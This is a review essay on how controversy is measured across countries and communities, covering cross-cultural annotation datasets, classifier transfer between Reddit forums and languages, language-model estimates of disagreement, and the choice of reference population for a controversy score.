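| Sznajder and colleagues | 3,561 edit-protected Wikipedia topics | Crowd workers from unreported countries, asked about "people" | Share of raters who expect an argument, from 0 to 10 |
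| Sun and colleagues | 29,201 Quora questions | Apple raters with long residence in English-speaking Western Europe, asked about the "Western world" | Average ratings of likely emotion and disagreement, with a cut-off of 4 for each |
| Lee and colleagues | 51,197 questions based on Korean headlines, issues and petitions | 258 crowd workers, all but one from South Korea | Majority label for sensitivity, with a type |
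| Voria and colleagues | 12,801 prompts from Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT | Two trained annotators, with no public specified | Agreed label for sensitivity |
| Oh and colleagues | 19,439 questions in Korean | South Korean society | Inclusion |
| Banerjee | 9,493 common questions, plus local sets | 11 cultures defined by language, with questions from a language model | Inclusion |
| Wang and colleagues | Six debate topics | No public specified; two of the three "highly controversial" topics are mainly American | "Highly" or "moderately" controversial |
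| Cisneros-Velarde | 30 polemic topics | No public specified; GPT-5 proposed the first list | Inclusion |
| OpenAI | 100 political and cultural topics | United States | Inclusion |
| Anthropic | 150 political topics | Mainly the United States | Inclusion |

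## Do raters from different countries disagree about the same items?

SQuARe's Korean raters and DELPHI's European raters read different questions and followed different instructions, so their labels can't show whether Koreans and Europeans would disagree about the same question. Researchers isolate the effect of the population by giving raters in several countries identical items and instructions.

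In the main studies of this kind, raters judge whether a text is offensive or hateful. Their labels are relevant to controversy only if we treat each one as a stance on that question and the spread of labels as a measure of disagreement. A text can be offensive without being controversial. If all raters agree that a slur is hateful, for example, its contention is zero. They may also agree that a polite sentence about abortion is harmless, even though they disagree about abortion itself.

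In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 records for safety datasets and found only eight datasets that reported both where raters came from and details such as age and gender. In four of the eight, balanced numbers of raters from different countries labelled the same items.

Other projects ask raters to judge material for their own locale, meaning a language as used in a particular place. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark, three raters decide whether a model's response respects the norms of the locale it was written for. This helps show what people there object to. But when raters in two locales judge different responses, their ratings may differ because of the responses rather than the raters.

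### One set of comments, 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) built the largest of the four balanced datasets, *D3CODE*. They asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate English-language social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They grouped the countries into eight regions, such as Latin America and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments.

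A companion study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), has the same number of comments and the same number of participants in each region. The two papers therefore analyse the same dataset, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In the companion study, average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere to 1.19 in the Arab countries, where 0 means "not offensive at all". Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. But Davani and colleagues attribute far more of the variance in ratings to differences between individuals (39.5%) than to country (2.9%) or region (0.7%).

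As the model is described, these shares reflect how strictly people rate comments overall, so two countries that are equally strict on average but object to different comments would look the same. Agreement on individual comments is a better guide, and it was low both within and between regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 between them and raters from elsewhere. In six of the eight regions, raters agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders, but even there, knowing a rater's region did little to help predict how they would label a comment.

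Disagreement also depended on the type of comment. Comments that name social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people, had a mean standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for randomly selected comments and 0.31 for comments with moral content. Davani and colleagues drew the "random" comments mainly from those that had already divided an earlier set of raters, so the sample is not typical. The researchers describe no such filter for the moral comments, which may partly explain why those comments caused less disagreement.

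It is also unclear what these standard deviations measure. Davani and colleagues describe them in the text as the spread of the labels on each comment, but in a figure caption as the spread of the regions' majority votes. Only the first would include disagreement within regions, so comments about social groups might divide people everywhere or mainly divide one region from another.

For some comments, the majority label depends on the region. One commenter complained about transgender athletes and blamed feminism. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found the comment offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere and the Indian region did not. Another commenter asked whether Americans' growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Majorities in North America and the Indian region, among others,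 found that comment offensive, but majorities in Oceania and Western Europe did not. A filter would therefore be trained to flag both comments if its developer hired only North American raters, but to allow both if the raters were all Western European.

Davani and colleagues chose these examples because they split the regions most. With three raters per region, such splits can happen by chance. If people in every region were evenly divided on a comment, the majority votes of the raters in the eight regions would still split four to four about 27% of the time.

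The companion study also compares each region's majority votes with the scores of Perspective, a commercial tool that predicts how toxic a comment is. The correlation was highest for Latin America and the Arab countries and lowest for Oceania and the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Perspective gives high scores while raters in those last two regions gave low ones. A large number of "not offensive" labels could lower a correlation by leaving less variation to predict, but a uniform difference in strictness wouldn't. Davani and colleagues are also concerned about the low correlation for North America, since they assume that most websites using Perspective's English version are based there.

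### Five English-speaking countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared fewer countries but used more raters in each. (The lead author is not the Lee of SQuARe.) Their dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts, 980 from an existing, mostly American dataset and 600 from Reddit and YouTube discussions in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Five raters from each of those countries and five from the United States labelled every post as hate speech or not, and the majority vote in each country decided that country's label for the post.

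The countries' labels differed on 692 posts, or 44%. On average, two countries gave the same label to 78.8% of posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, at 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa least often, at 74.0%. Agreement was lower on the 600 newly collected posts (76%) than on the mostly American ones (80%).

Two countries can have opposite majorities and similar contention, as with American adults and scientists on pesticides. Countries whose labels match can also differ in contention. If all five British raters and three of the five Singaporeans call a post hateful, the labels match, but contention is 0 in Britain and 0.96 in Singapore. The 692 posts are those on which the majorities differed, so CREHate could contain many others contested in only one country.

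Lee and colleagues told raters to consider how people of their own nationality would think about each post. This makes the labels harder to interpret because they are partly guesses about compatriots, as in perceived controversy. Raters who followed the instruction may have set aside their own unusual views, which would make each country look more united than it is.

To find out why countries disagreed, two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts. They inferred the reasons from the posts without asking the raters. Sarcasm was the most common, followed by personal bias, swearing and missing information, including the cultural knowledge needed to follow a post. "Personal bias" mostly meant that the post was about a divisive subject such as politics or Covid-19. The researchers looked only at posts that divided countries. Sarcasm may be just as common in posts that divide people within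 one country, so its frequency here doesn't show that nationality affects how people read it.

### Four explanations for a gap

Two countries' labels can differ for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different test:

| Possible reason | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Chance: each country has few raters | Compare two panels from the same country, or recruit many more raters |
| Recruitment: different kinds of people signed up in each country | Use the same channel and quotas everywhere, or compare two channels within one country |
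| Understanding: some raters don't know a word, a joke or an event | Give half the raters a definition or background note |
| Values: raters understand a text in the same way but judge it differently | Measure raters' values separately and check that they understood the items |

### Chance

Small panels from different countries can reach different verdicts even when opinion is the same in each country. Suppose 70% of people in every country consider a post hateful. With five panels of five raters, as in CREHate, the panels' majority votes would still not all agree 59% of the time. With eight panels of three, the minimum panel size in D3CODE, the figure would be 86%.

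To measure how much disagreement chance alone would produce, Lee and colleagues repeatedly formed two panels of five from all 25 raters of each post, regardless of country. These mixed panels agreed 81% of the time, only about two percentage points more than the average pair of countries, so most of the disagreement between countries also appears between panels formed at random. The difference is still too large to be due to chance, and Singapore and South Africa fall far below the random panels' 81%.

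Mixed panels are an imperfect baseline because they contain people from different countries. Comparing two panels of five British raters would show how much disagreement to expect within Britain, but CREHate has only one British panel per post.

Larger panels mostly remove this problem. Saakyan and colleagues' reanalysis includes a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations, each rated by an average of 52 people from the United States and India. Another dataset contains severity ratings for 66 harmful topics, with an average of 742 raters per topic from eight countries. With about 90 raters per country, a 70% majority rule would almost never produce conflicting labels by chance.

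Saakyan and colleagues grouped countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey and tested whether a rater's zone helped predict ratings. Zone helped in six of the eight datasets, including both of these. On average, it accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters, roughly as much as age, gender and ethnicity combined.

CREHate was one of the two exceptions. This is consistent with its 692 conflicting labels, because the test measures whether some zones are stricter or more lenient overall. Singaporeans and Australians could object to different posts but to a similar number of them.

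### Recruitment

Lee and colleagues recruited Australian, British and South African raters through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They used Amazon's Mechanical Turk for Americans and a service called Tictag for Singaporeans. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, but its raters were also recruited differently, and CREHate's data can't separate the effect of country from the effect of recruitment.

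The panels also differed in age. People in their twenties made up 73% of the South African raters and 3% of the American ones, so comparing the two countries also means comparing young raters with middle-aged ones.

A national panel may also contain few of the people a post is about. One Singaporean post complains about the attitude of Malays. Majorities in Australia and Britain labelled it hateful, while the majority in Singapore did not. Most Malays in Singapore are Muslim, but only 5% of the Singaporean raters were, so few of the raters can have been Malay. The Singaporean label may reflect what non-Malay Singaporeans think of such complaints.

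D3CODE has quotas for age and gender, and the regional differences remained after Davani and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and socio-economic status one at a time. But the panels still differed in age, with about two thirds of the Chinese raters between 30 and 50 and 72% of the Vietnamese raters 30 or younger. Chinese raters gave by far the lowest scores, which Davani and colleagues acknowledge could be an artifact of the panel.

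Everyone in D3CODE also had to read and write English well. Fluent English speakers in Japan or Egypt may be more familiar with American arguments than other people in those countries, which could make the differences between countries look smaller than they would in a general sample.

### Understanding

Raters in D3CODE could answer "I do not understand this message". This response made up about 6% of answers from North America, Oceania and Western Europe, and 2% from sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. If English were the main obstacle, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps raters in some regions were less willing to admit confusion, or didn't notice that they had missed a reference. Davani and colleagues removed these answers, but any misunderstandings that raters didn't report remain in the data.

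Half the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive". Regional differences were somewhat weaker among these raters but still significant, which suggests that different ideas of what "offensive" means explain only part of them. The definition could not help raters understand an unfamiliar event or joke.

*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) gave raters the items in their own languages. The researchers translated the captions of 300 memes from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had native speakers correct the translations. At least five raters from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China then labelled every meme. All of them were recruited through Prolific, which avoids CREHate's mixture of platforms. Pairs of countries gave the same label 74% of the time on average, compared with 79% for panels that mixed raters from different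 countries. The United States and India agreed least, at 67%.

Bui and colleagues then asked seven bilingual people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why raters in the two countries had disagreed. Language errors accounted for only 5.2% of the reasons. Another 31% involved historical or political context, or stereotypes that don't exist in one of the countries. Bui and colleagues count these as cultural differences, but many could be differences in knowledge rather than values. For example, one meme is a joke about arriving in Cologne in time for New Year, and Germany was the only country where most raters called it hate speech. Raters elsewhere may not have known about the sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve in 2015, which set off a dispute over refugees.

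Translation can also create differences. *XDecideBench* (2026), a test of models in many languages, compares ratings from RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity dataset with three raters in each locale. Across 37 non-English locales, the local median rating on a five-level scale matched the English median for only 45.7% of items. Agreement ranged from 23% in Slovak to 58% in Brazilian Portuguese. These figures can't show how much of the gap is due to values, because the wording and the raters both change between locales, and chance can strongly affect the median of three ratings.

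### Values

D3CODE's raters also completed a questionnaire about their moral views, which allows a more direct test of the role of values. In the companion study, people who put more weight on caring for others and on purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation) tended to rate items as more offensive. These concerns explained part of the difference between regions.

Moral values also mattered within countries. A rater who scored one point above the national average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher, while the national average had no clear effect. With only 21 countries, the study could have missed an effect of national values. Still, the results suggest that a developer who recruits people with similar moral views in many countries could miss much of the disagreement within each one.

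Differences in values may also be limited to particular subjects. In Multi3Hate, American and German raters agreed on the labels for 73% of the memes about transgender people, but American and Chinese raters agreed on only 42%. The transgender category used only three of the 45 image templates, and the memes were in different languages. For memes about religion, raters from every pair of countries agreed at least 74% of the time.

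## Does a model that learned controversy from one population recognise it in another?

A model that perfectly reproduced the American labels in Multi3Hate would match the Chinese labels on only 42% of the memes about transgender people, because that is how often the two countries' raters agreed. Reversing the model's labels for these memes would raise the match to 58%.

A model trained on one population can fail in another for two reasons:

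- The new population discusses different items. A filter trained on American posts may miss a Danish quarrel over a wind farm because nothing like it appeared in the training data.
- The new population judges the same items differently. The filter may flag a Danish post about firearm licences because Americans argue about them, even if the Danes who read it all agree.

More American data can reduce the first kind of failure, especially if Americans label some Danish posts. It can't fix the second, because every extra label would still come from an American.

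### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose people in populations A and B both label B's posts as controversial or not, and their labels agree on a share r of the posts. A model that predicts A's labels perfectly then has accuracy r when measured against B's labels.

Real models also make mistakes about A. Let a be the share of B's posts on which the model matches A's labels. If its mistakes are unrelated to where the two populations disagree, then

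accuracy on B = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

The second product is needed because there are only two labels, so when A's and B's labels differ, a wrong guess at A's label matches B's. With invented values of 0.8 for a and 0.7 for r, the accuracy is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, or 62%. A developer who kept collecting labels from A could raise that to 70% at most.

A model trained on A's labels can beat r only if its predictions differ from those labels in ways that bring them closer to B's. That can happen if A's labels come from small panels, since a model that averages out their chance errors may match B better than the raw labels do. But the model can't learn from A's labels where B's opinions really differ from A's.

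In CREHate, the five-country study of hate speech, a model that predicted the Singaporean labels perfectly would match only 74.0% of the South African ones, partly because each country's panel was so small.

A developer can estimate r before training a model by having both populations label the same few hundred posts. With 400 posts and a true value of 70%, the estimate would usually be within about five percentage points. After training, the developer can compare the model's output with A's labels on those posts to see how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar items.

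In an extreme example from Wikipedia's lists of edit wars, Yasseri and colleagues found that 88 of the 100 most contested Spanish articles were not on the English, German or French lists. A model that identified exactly the English top 100 would therefore find at most 12 of the Spanish top 100. The lists probably differ both because editors care about different topics and because they disagree to different degrees about the same topics. English editors may have little interest in Club América, and they fought over global warming more than Spanish-language editors did.

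Overall accuracy would not reveal this failure. If both editions had the same million articles, the detector would miss at least 88 Spanish disputes and wrongly flag at least 88 other articles, but it could still classify about 99.98% of articles correctly.

### Six communities on Reddit

In *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, Hessel and Lee (2019) tested whether models trained to predict controversy in one Reddit community could predict it in another. They used more than 15,000 discussions, posted up to February 2014, from six forums: AskMen, AskWomen, Fitness, LifeProTips, personalfinance and relationships. The language model they used, BERT, is now old, but few experiments show so directly what happens when the training population changes.

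They took their labels from votes. For each post with at least 30 comments, they estimated the percentage of votes that were upvotes. Reddit adds noise to its vote counts to discourage manipulation, so they requested each figure ten times, averaged the results and dropped posts with unstable figures. They then ranked the remaining posts within each forum, labelling the quarter with the lowest share of upvotes "controversial" and the quarter with the highest "non-controversial". They left out the middle half and the few posts that had more downvotes than upvotes.

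The models used two kinds of information:

- Text features represent the words of the post and of its early comments.
- Structure features describe the shape and speed of the discussion, such as how quickly people replied, how long the chains of replies grew, and what share of comments answered the post directly.

Guessing would be right half the time, because the two labels were equally common. Within each forum, a model given only the post's text was right between 63.9% and 67.7% of the time. Predictions that used early comments were usually more accurate than the best ones available at posting time, and the comments' text helped more than their structure.

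Hessel and Lee's model predicted controversy on the AskMen forum less accurately when it was trained on AskWomen instead of AskMen. Using text and structure features from the first hour of discussion, the model trained on AskMen classified 65.6% of AskMen posts correctly, and the model trained on AskWomen classified 55.8% correctly. Guessing would get 50%, so training on the other forum removed 63% of the gain over guessing.

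For models that used only structure features, training on AskMen and testing on AskWomen, or the reverse, reduced accuracy very little, although these models were less accurate to begin with. A model trained on Fitness sometimes predicted personalfinance posts better than one trained on personalfinance. Hessel and Lee suspect this is because Fitness had the most posts, about 3,900, and personalfinance the fewest, about 1,000.

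Unlike text features, structure features give the model some evidence of how the new community is reacting, because they describe the speed and shape of its replies. A platform can't use that evidence to warn someone before they post, and it would be less useful in a forum where people reply slowly.

The experiment can't separate the two causes of failure, because members of different forums didn't vote on the same posts. "Crossfit" was among the most controversial terms in Fitness, but members of the other forums may not have discussed it. "My parents" was associated with controversy in personalfinance and with a lack of it in relationships. This may reflect a difference in topic rather than judgment, since the typical phrases were "live with my parents" in personalfinance and "my parents got divorced" in relationships. Even if members of both forums would judge each post the same way, a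 model that relies on the shared words would still make mistakes.

### What the quartile labels hide

Labelling the bottom quarter of each forum's posts as controversial gives every forum the same share of controversial posts, however much its members disagree. The posts labelled controversial had 66% upvotes on average in AskMen and 72% in personalfinance. If upvotes and downvotes count as opposing stances, contention at those averages is 0.90 for AskMen and 0.81 for personalfinance.

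A post with 75% upvotes could therefore be labelled controversial in one forum and fall in the unlabelled middle of another, even if readers voted the same way in both. This is a problem for a platform that wants to send every post above a fixed level of disagreement to a moderator. A model trained on these labels predicts which posts are divisive by their own forum's standards, so the platform would need other data to compare forums.

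Dropping the middle half also makes the task easier. The non-controversial posts had at least 90% upvotes on average, so the models only had to separate clearly different groups. They would probably make more mistakes on a forum's full range of posts.

The labels closely matched Reddit's own ranking of controversial posts in the six forums. Hessel and Lee left out other forums where the match was weaker, including PoliticalDiscussion, so their results may not apply to political forums. A platform might most want to use such a model there.

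### Other communities and other languages

In *X-Posts Explained*, Guimarães and Weikum (2021) compared four forums that differ more: US politics, world news, relationships and soccer. They trained a separate classifier for each to predict whether a discussion would produce an "X-post", meaning a comment that Reddit had marked as controversial or that had at least four more downvotes than upvotes. The classifiers behaved differently, and different features were useful in each forum.

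Part of that difference may come from the label. Going by their counts, Reddit had marked about 66% of the X-posts in the 2016 politics data as controversial, but only about 40% of those in relationships. The rest qualified only because of heavy downvoting, which can mean that nearly everyone disliked a comment. A classifier moved from politics to relationships would therefore have to predict a different mixture of disagreement and disapproval under the same label.

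The disputes also changed over time within a forum. Guimarães and Weikum listed the names most typical of discussions with X-posts. Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, came first for politics in 2016 but was not in the top twenty for 2017. A model's idea of what is controversial can therefore become outdated even for the community that supplied its labels.

Discussion activity seems to be a useful signal of controversy in many languages. In *Analysis and Prediction of Multilingual Controversy on Reddit*, Koncar, Walk and Helic (2021) studied comments in six languages and found that user activity was the best predictor of controversy in all of them. Controversial comments drew faster and more frequent replies, and were also more negative and harder to read. This agrees with Hessel and Lee's findings on structure features. But each language could still need a different threshold,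 for instance if people in one community reply faster to everything.

Tests with newer language models often concern hate speech, where transfer between languages is a research topic of its own. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trains a classifier on each of 14 languages and tests it on the other 13, a design that would also suit controversy. The results for the 182 pairs can show which languages' data can substitute for one another, and whether a language's own data works better. It is harder to tell why a pair fails, because the datasets also differ in region and domain.

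Vocabulary can cause errors even when two populations agree. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Nozza with English, Italian and Spanish, in which models mistook taboo words in the new language for signs of hate. People can swear in Italian without expressing hate, and Italian and English speakers might agree perfectly about which posts are hateful. In that case r would be 1, and better knowledge of Italian could fix the errors without any new judgments from Italians.

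### A scorer trained on Wikipedia topics

Seckin and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the Wikipedia topics that Sznajder and colleagues' crowd workers had scored for controversy. On topics held back from training, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with the workers' ranking. The researchers then used the model to score posts from a collection of more than 1.4 million on 50 Reddit forums.

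Two of the researchers labelled 250 posts to check the scores. The model reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen post they called controversial above a randomly chosen one they didn't 90% of the time. This is a good result for a model trained on encyclopedia topics, and it shows that the model still works when the text changes from short descriptions to informal posts.

The researchers' labels, like the crowd workers' ratings, record perceived controversy, so the check doesn't show that the model can predict what divides a Reddit forum's own members. Those members' votes would have been a natural second test, since Hessel and Lee had shown that such votes can supply labels.

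The two tests could easily give different results. One post in the data argues that the United States should adopt universal healthcare to help small businesses, and the model scores it higher than 98% of posts. That seems right for the American public. In a forum whose members nearly all favour universal healthcare, the same post might get 95% upvotes, which would give it a contention of 0.19. An argument over CrossFit could divide the Fitness forum and still get a low score, since most people outside the forum have no view on it.

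The model gave high scores to posts about the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, although its training topics date from 2019. Seckin and colleagues take this as a sign that it can recognise new disputes. But the riot resembles older controversies about American politics, so it is an easier test than a new dispute in a country that the training topics barely cover. Seckin and colleagues recommend retraining the model regularly and adapting it to each platform with that platform's data.

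### Asking a language model which topics divide countries

A developer can also ask a large language model what is controversial instead of training a new model. Large language models learn from text written by many populations in unknown proportions, so their reference population is harder to identify than a labelled dataset's.

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the pattern of disagreement in the World Values Survey. For each country and topic, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to two opposite statements, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never". They averaged the difference over several wordings to get a score, then checked whether the topics whose scores varied most between countries were also those on which the survey's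 national averages varied most. *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (2023) had made a similar comparison.

None of the five models passed. Their correlations with the survey were between −0.20 and −0.04, whereas a correct ranking of the topics would give a correlation close to 1. On eight topics from a 2013 Pew survey, two models reached about 0.61, but with so few topics, only correlations above about 0.71 are statistically significant. Views on homosexuality varied more between countries than views on almost any other topic in both surveys, yet two of the models ranked it among the topics on which countries agreed most.

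Mohammadi and colleagues also conclude that models underestimate disagreement, because the models' scores varied much less than the survey averages. That conclusion is less secure because the survey averages lie on a scale from −1 to 1, while the model scores, as described, are differences between log probabilities. Multiplying every model score by ten would multiply the variance by a hundred without changing which topics rank as most divisive.

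The models were also small, and some were several years old when the study appeared. They were two versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and small versions of OPT, BLOOM and Qwen. The largest had 774 million parameters. Meijer and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2024, but the research teams overlapped, so the two papers don't independently confirm it, and neither is good evidence about the assistants people use now.

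*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) included newer models. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.50 with the national averages in the World Values Survey and at 0.62 with those from Pew. Size alone didn't explain the improvement, since a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 had correlations close to zero. However, the researchers used a different method to obtain scores from the OpenAI models.

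These correlations cover countries and topics together, so a model could do fairly well without distinguishing between countries, just by rating divorce as more acceptable than theft everywhere. The average errors are also a poor guide to controversy. Across all the models, they were larger for stealing property, which people condemn nearly everywhere, than for abortion or homosexuality. This is probably because theft's average ratings are near the bottom of the scale, so a model that gives it a middling score has a large error.

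*Echoes of Power* (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek more directly how far each question in a set was likely to divide American and Chinese viewpoints. Each model predicted minimal divergence for only one question. ChatGPT's was whether Brexit had been beneficial for Europe. That prediction may be right, since neither country voted in the referendum. But a developer who read it as a general controversy score would conclude that the question was settled, when it is one of the most evenly divided in recent British politics.

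### Estimating disagreement within a country

None of these tests covers disagreement within countries, where most of it lies. They rely on national averages or compare one country with another.

On a yes-or-no question, a country's average answer is enough to calculate its contention, because the average is the share who say yes. On a ten-point scale, the average is not enough, because 5.5 could mean that everyone chose 5 or 6, or that half the country chose 1 and the other half 10. On the four political dimensions that Ibrahim and colleagues measured, the correlation between a country's average opinion and the spread of its opinions was between −0.24 and +0.22, so the average accounts for at most about 6% of the differences in spread. A language model that had learned every national average could not use those averages to identify which publics were divided.

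A better test compares a model's full distribution of answers with a country's. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) does this for questions from the World Values Survey, although the model in its examples, Google's PaLM, is out of date. The paper's two main measures are L1 distance, which adds up the differences between the model's and the survey's percentages, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to an answer that some people chose.

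The second measure is closer to what a controversy score needs. Suppose one country splits 50–50 and the model predicts 70–30, while another splits 80–20 and the model predicts 100–0. The L1 distance is 0.4 in both cases. The error in contention is 0.16 in the first country (1.00 against 0.84) but 0.64 in the second, where the model predicts no minority. Kullback–Leibler divergence is small in the first country and infinite in the second.

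Researchers also ask models to predict how individual people would answer. In *LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025), conventional statistical models trained on large amounts of survey data were slightly more accurate than language models without such training. Accuracy varied between demographic groups.

Choosing the model that best predicts individuals' answers can produce worse controversy scores. If 70% of a population says yes, a model that predicts yes for everybody is right 70% of the time, and its simulated population has a contention of zero. A model that answers at random in the correct proportions is right only 58% of the time, but its simulated population has the true contention of 0.84.

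The choice of questions also matters in comparisons between countries. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) tests American and Chinese models on both countries, with a separate list of questions for each country. The American list includes abortion, gun control and immigration. If a model did better on the American sample, that could be because it had learned more about Americans or because their answers to those questions were easier to predict.

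A researcher could test a current model directly by asking it for the share of people in a country who hold each view, calculating contention from its answer and comparing the result with a poll. Pew's 25-country survey would be a demanding test, because contention over homosexuality ranges from 0.15 in Nigeria to 0.99 in South Korea. The poll would have to be newer than the model's training data. Otherwise, a good result might only show that the model had memorised the published percentages.

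### Changing the language of the prompt

The language of a question can change which side of a dispute a model supports. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 political issues. Seven of these were disputes between countries with different languages, and the researchers asked seven of the models about them in both languages. The stance reversed between languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). For instance, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

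Some of those reversals may be due to chance. The researchers took the majority of only three answers in each language, and every model changed its stance at least once when they reworded a question. The prompts also often asked the model to choose a side, and those answers don't show whether it recognises that the matter is disputed.

The study measures the model's own stance, not its estimate of how much people disagree. Its results still matter for an assistant that must decide whether a question is contested. If the assistant favours Greece when it answers in Greek and Turkey when it answers in Turkish, users on each side may think the question is settled, although the two publics disagree. A developer who tests the assistant in only one language would miss this false consensus.

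Prompting a model in the local language doesn't reliably improve its match with local opinion. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) compared models with surveys from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Prompts in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the match by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with prompts in English. The researchers can't tell whether the cause is weaker knowledge of these cultures or weaker general ability in the languages. They also found that safety training can keep a model from expressing information it still contains about a population's views, so a poor answer doesn't prove that the information is missing.

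### Local labels

The most direct remedy is to collect labels from the population that the score should describe. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (2024), a systematic review, reports that models trained only on other languages do significantly worse than models also trained on even a few labels in the target language. This evidence is about offensive language, but it should apply to controversy at least to the extent that the problem is unfamiliar vocabulary and topics, since a few hundred local examples can supply both.

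Translating the training data is cheaper, but according to the review, translation errors and shifts in meaning can reduce performance. Even a flawless translation would keep the original population's judgments, so the same upper limit on performance would apply.

Adding local labels to the old ones creates another problem when the model has no information about which population it is scoring for. If A and B disagree about a post, a single output can be right for only one of them. The best possible accuracy, averaged over the two populations, is then

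(1 + r) / 2

In CREHate, the average pair of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts. A model trained on both countries that gives each post a single label could therefore average at most 89.4% accuracy across the two. It could reach this limit by always predicting one country's label, which would make it right about every post for that country and 78.8% of posts for the other.

Training on a new population can also make a model worse on the old one. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* points to experience replay, which mixes examples from the original data into the later training to limit the damage. Replay can preserve what the model learned about the old population, but it can't make one output match the judgments of two populations that disagree.

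### Giving the model a population

The limit disappears if the population is part of the input. A developer can then get separate scores for firearm licences in Denmark and in the United States. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trains language models this way on 259 questions from the World Values Survey. The model receives a population, a question and its answer options, and learns to produce the share of people who chose each option. A program can calculate contention from those shares, including the share with no stance if "don't know" is among the options.

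The study divides 65 countries into three groups, and does the same with the questions, to test the models on countries and questions they haven't seen. A developer entering a country without good polls needs the model to work for an unseen country, while a platform facing a new dispute needs it to work for an unseen question. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the other. Country is also a coarse way to describe a population. A model given only "United States" can't return separate scores for Democrats and Republicans, though contention over same-sex marriage in 2026 was 0.42 among Democrats and 0.89 among Republicans.

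The third option is a separate output for each population. The simplest version trains one model per population. Hessel and Lee's results support this where there is enough data, since the model trained on AskMen was almost ten points more accurate on AskMen than the one trained on AskWomen. Separate models can do worse where data is scarce. For personalfinance, which had only about 1,000 posts, structure features learned from Fitness sometimes worked better than those learned from its own posts.

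A compromise is to train one model on text from every population and give it a separate final layer for each. The shared part can learn vocabulary and topics from all the data, while each final layer learns one population's judgments. This design can't score a population that has no labels. A model that instead takes the population's name as input will score any country, even if it has learned little about the people there, so a developer would have to check that score against local data before using it.

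That check has to report accuracy for each population separately. If nine in ten test posts come from A, a model that is right 90% of the time on A and 60% on B has an overall accuracy of 87%. Scoring B's posts at random would lower that only to 86%.

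## Which population should a controversy score for an AI system refer to?

Even if a model returns a separate score for each population, its developer must still choose which score an assistant or a filter acts on. The developer can use polls, votes and labels to find out who disagrees, but not to decide whose disagreement should change what the system does, because that depends on values and on what the system is for. Jang and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, separating whether climate change is controversial to a particular group from the value judgment of whether it should be.

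The developer can make two kinds of mistake. *False balance* means treating a settled matter as open. In *Controversy Analysis and Detection*, a doctoral thesis on search engines, Dori-Hacohen (2017) warns that showing pro-anorexia opinions alongside treatments for anorexia could push people towards harm. *False consensus* means treating an open matter as settled, for example by giving one side of the abortion debate as the answer. To recognize either mistake, the developer needs a standard for what counts as settled. Philosophers of education have argued about such standards for decades, because teachers must decide which questions to teach with an answer and which to leave open.

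### Disagreement and reasonable disagreement

Under the *behavioural criterion*, an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. The philosopher Robert Dearden attributed this view to Charles Bailey, who had written about neutrality in teaching, and rejected it in 1981. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) sets out Dearden's two objections. The first is that children argue about capital cities and spelling, although the answers are well known. The second is that if it is enough for some people to assert a contrary opinion, "even the shape of the Earth becomes at once controversial", which would encourage people to confuse what is true with what some group believes.

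Contention is a behavioural measure, so both objections apply to it. It measures how evenly people divide, but not whether any of them have good reasons.

Michael Hand, who defended Dearden's alternative in 2008, thinks the first objection fails. In his view the children really are having a controversy, but the important question is whether their teacher should treat the matter as open. Hand adds that some questions have several defensible answers but are too remote from people's concerns to cause much dispute. Contention would be close to zero for these questions, since hardly anybody has a stance on them.

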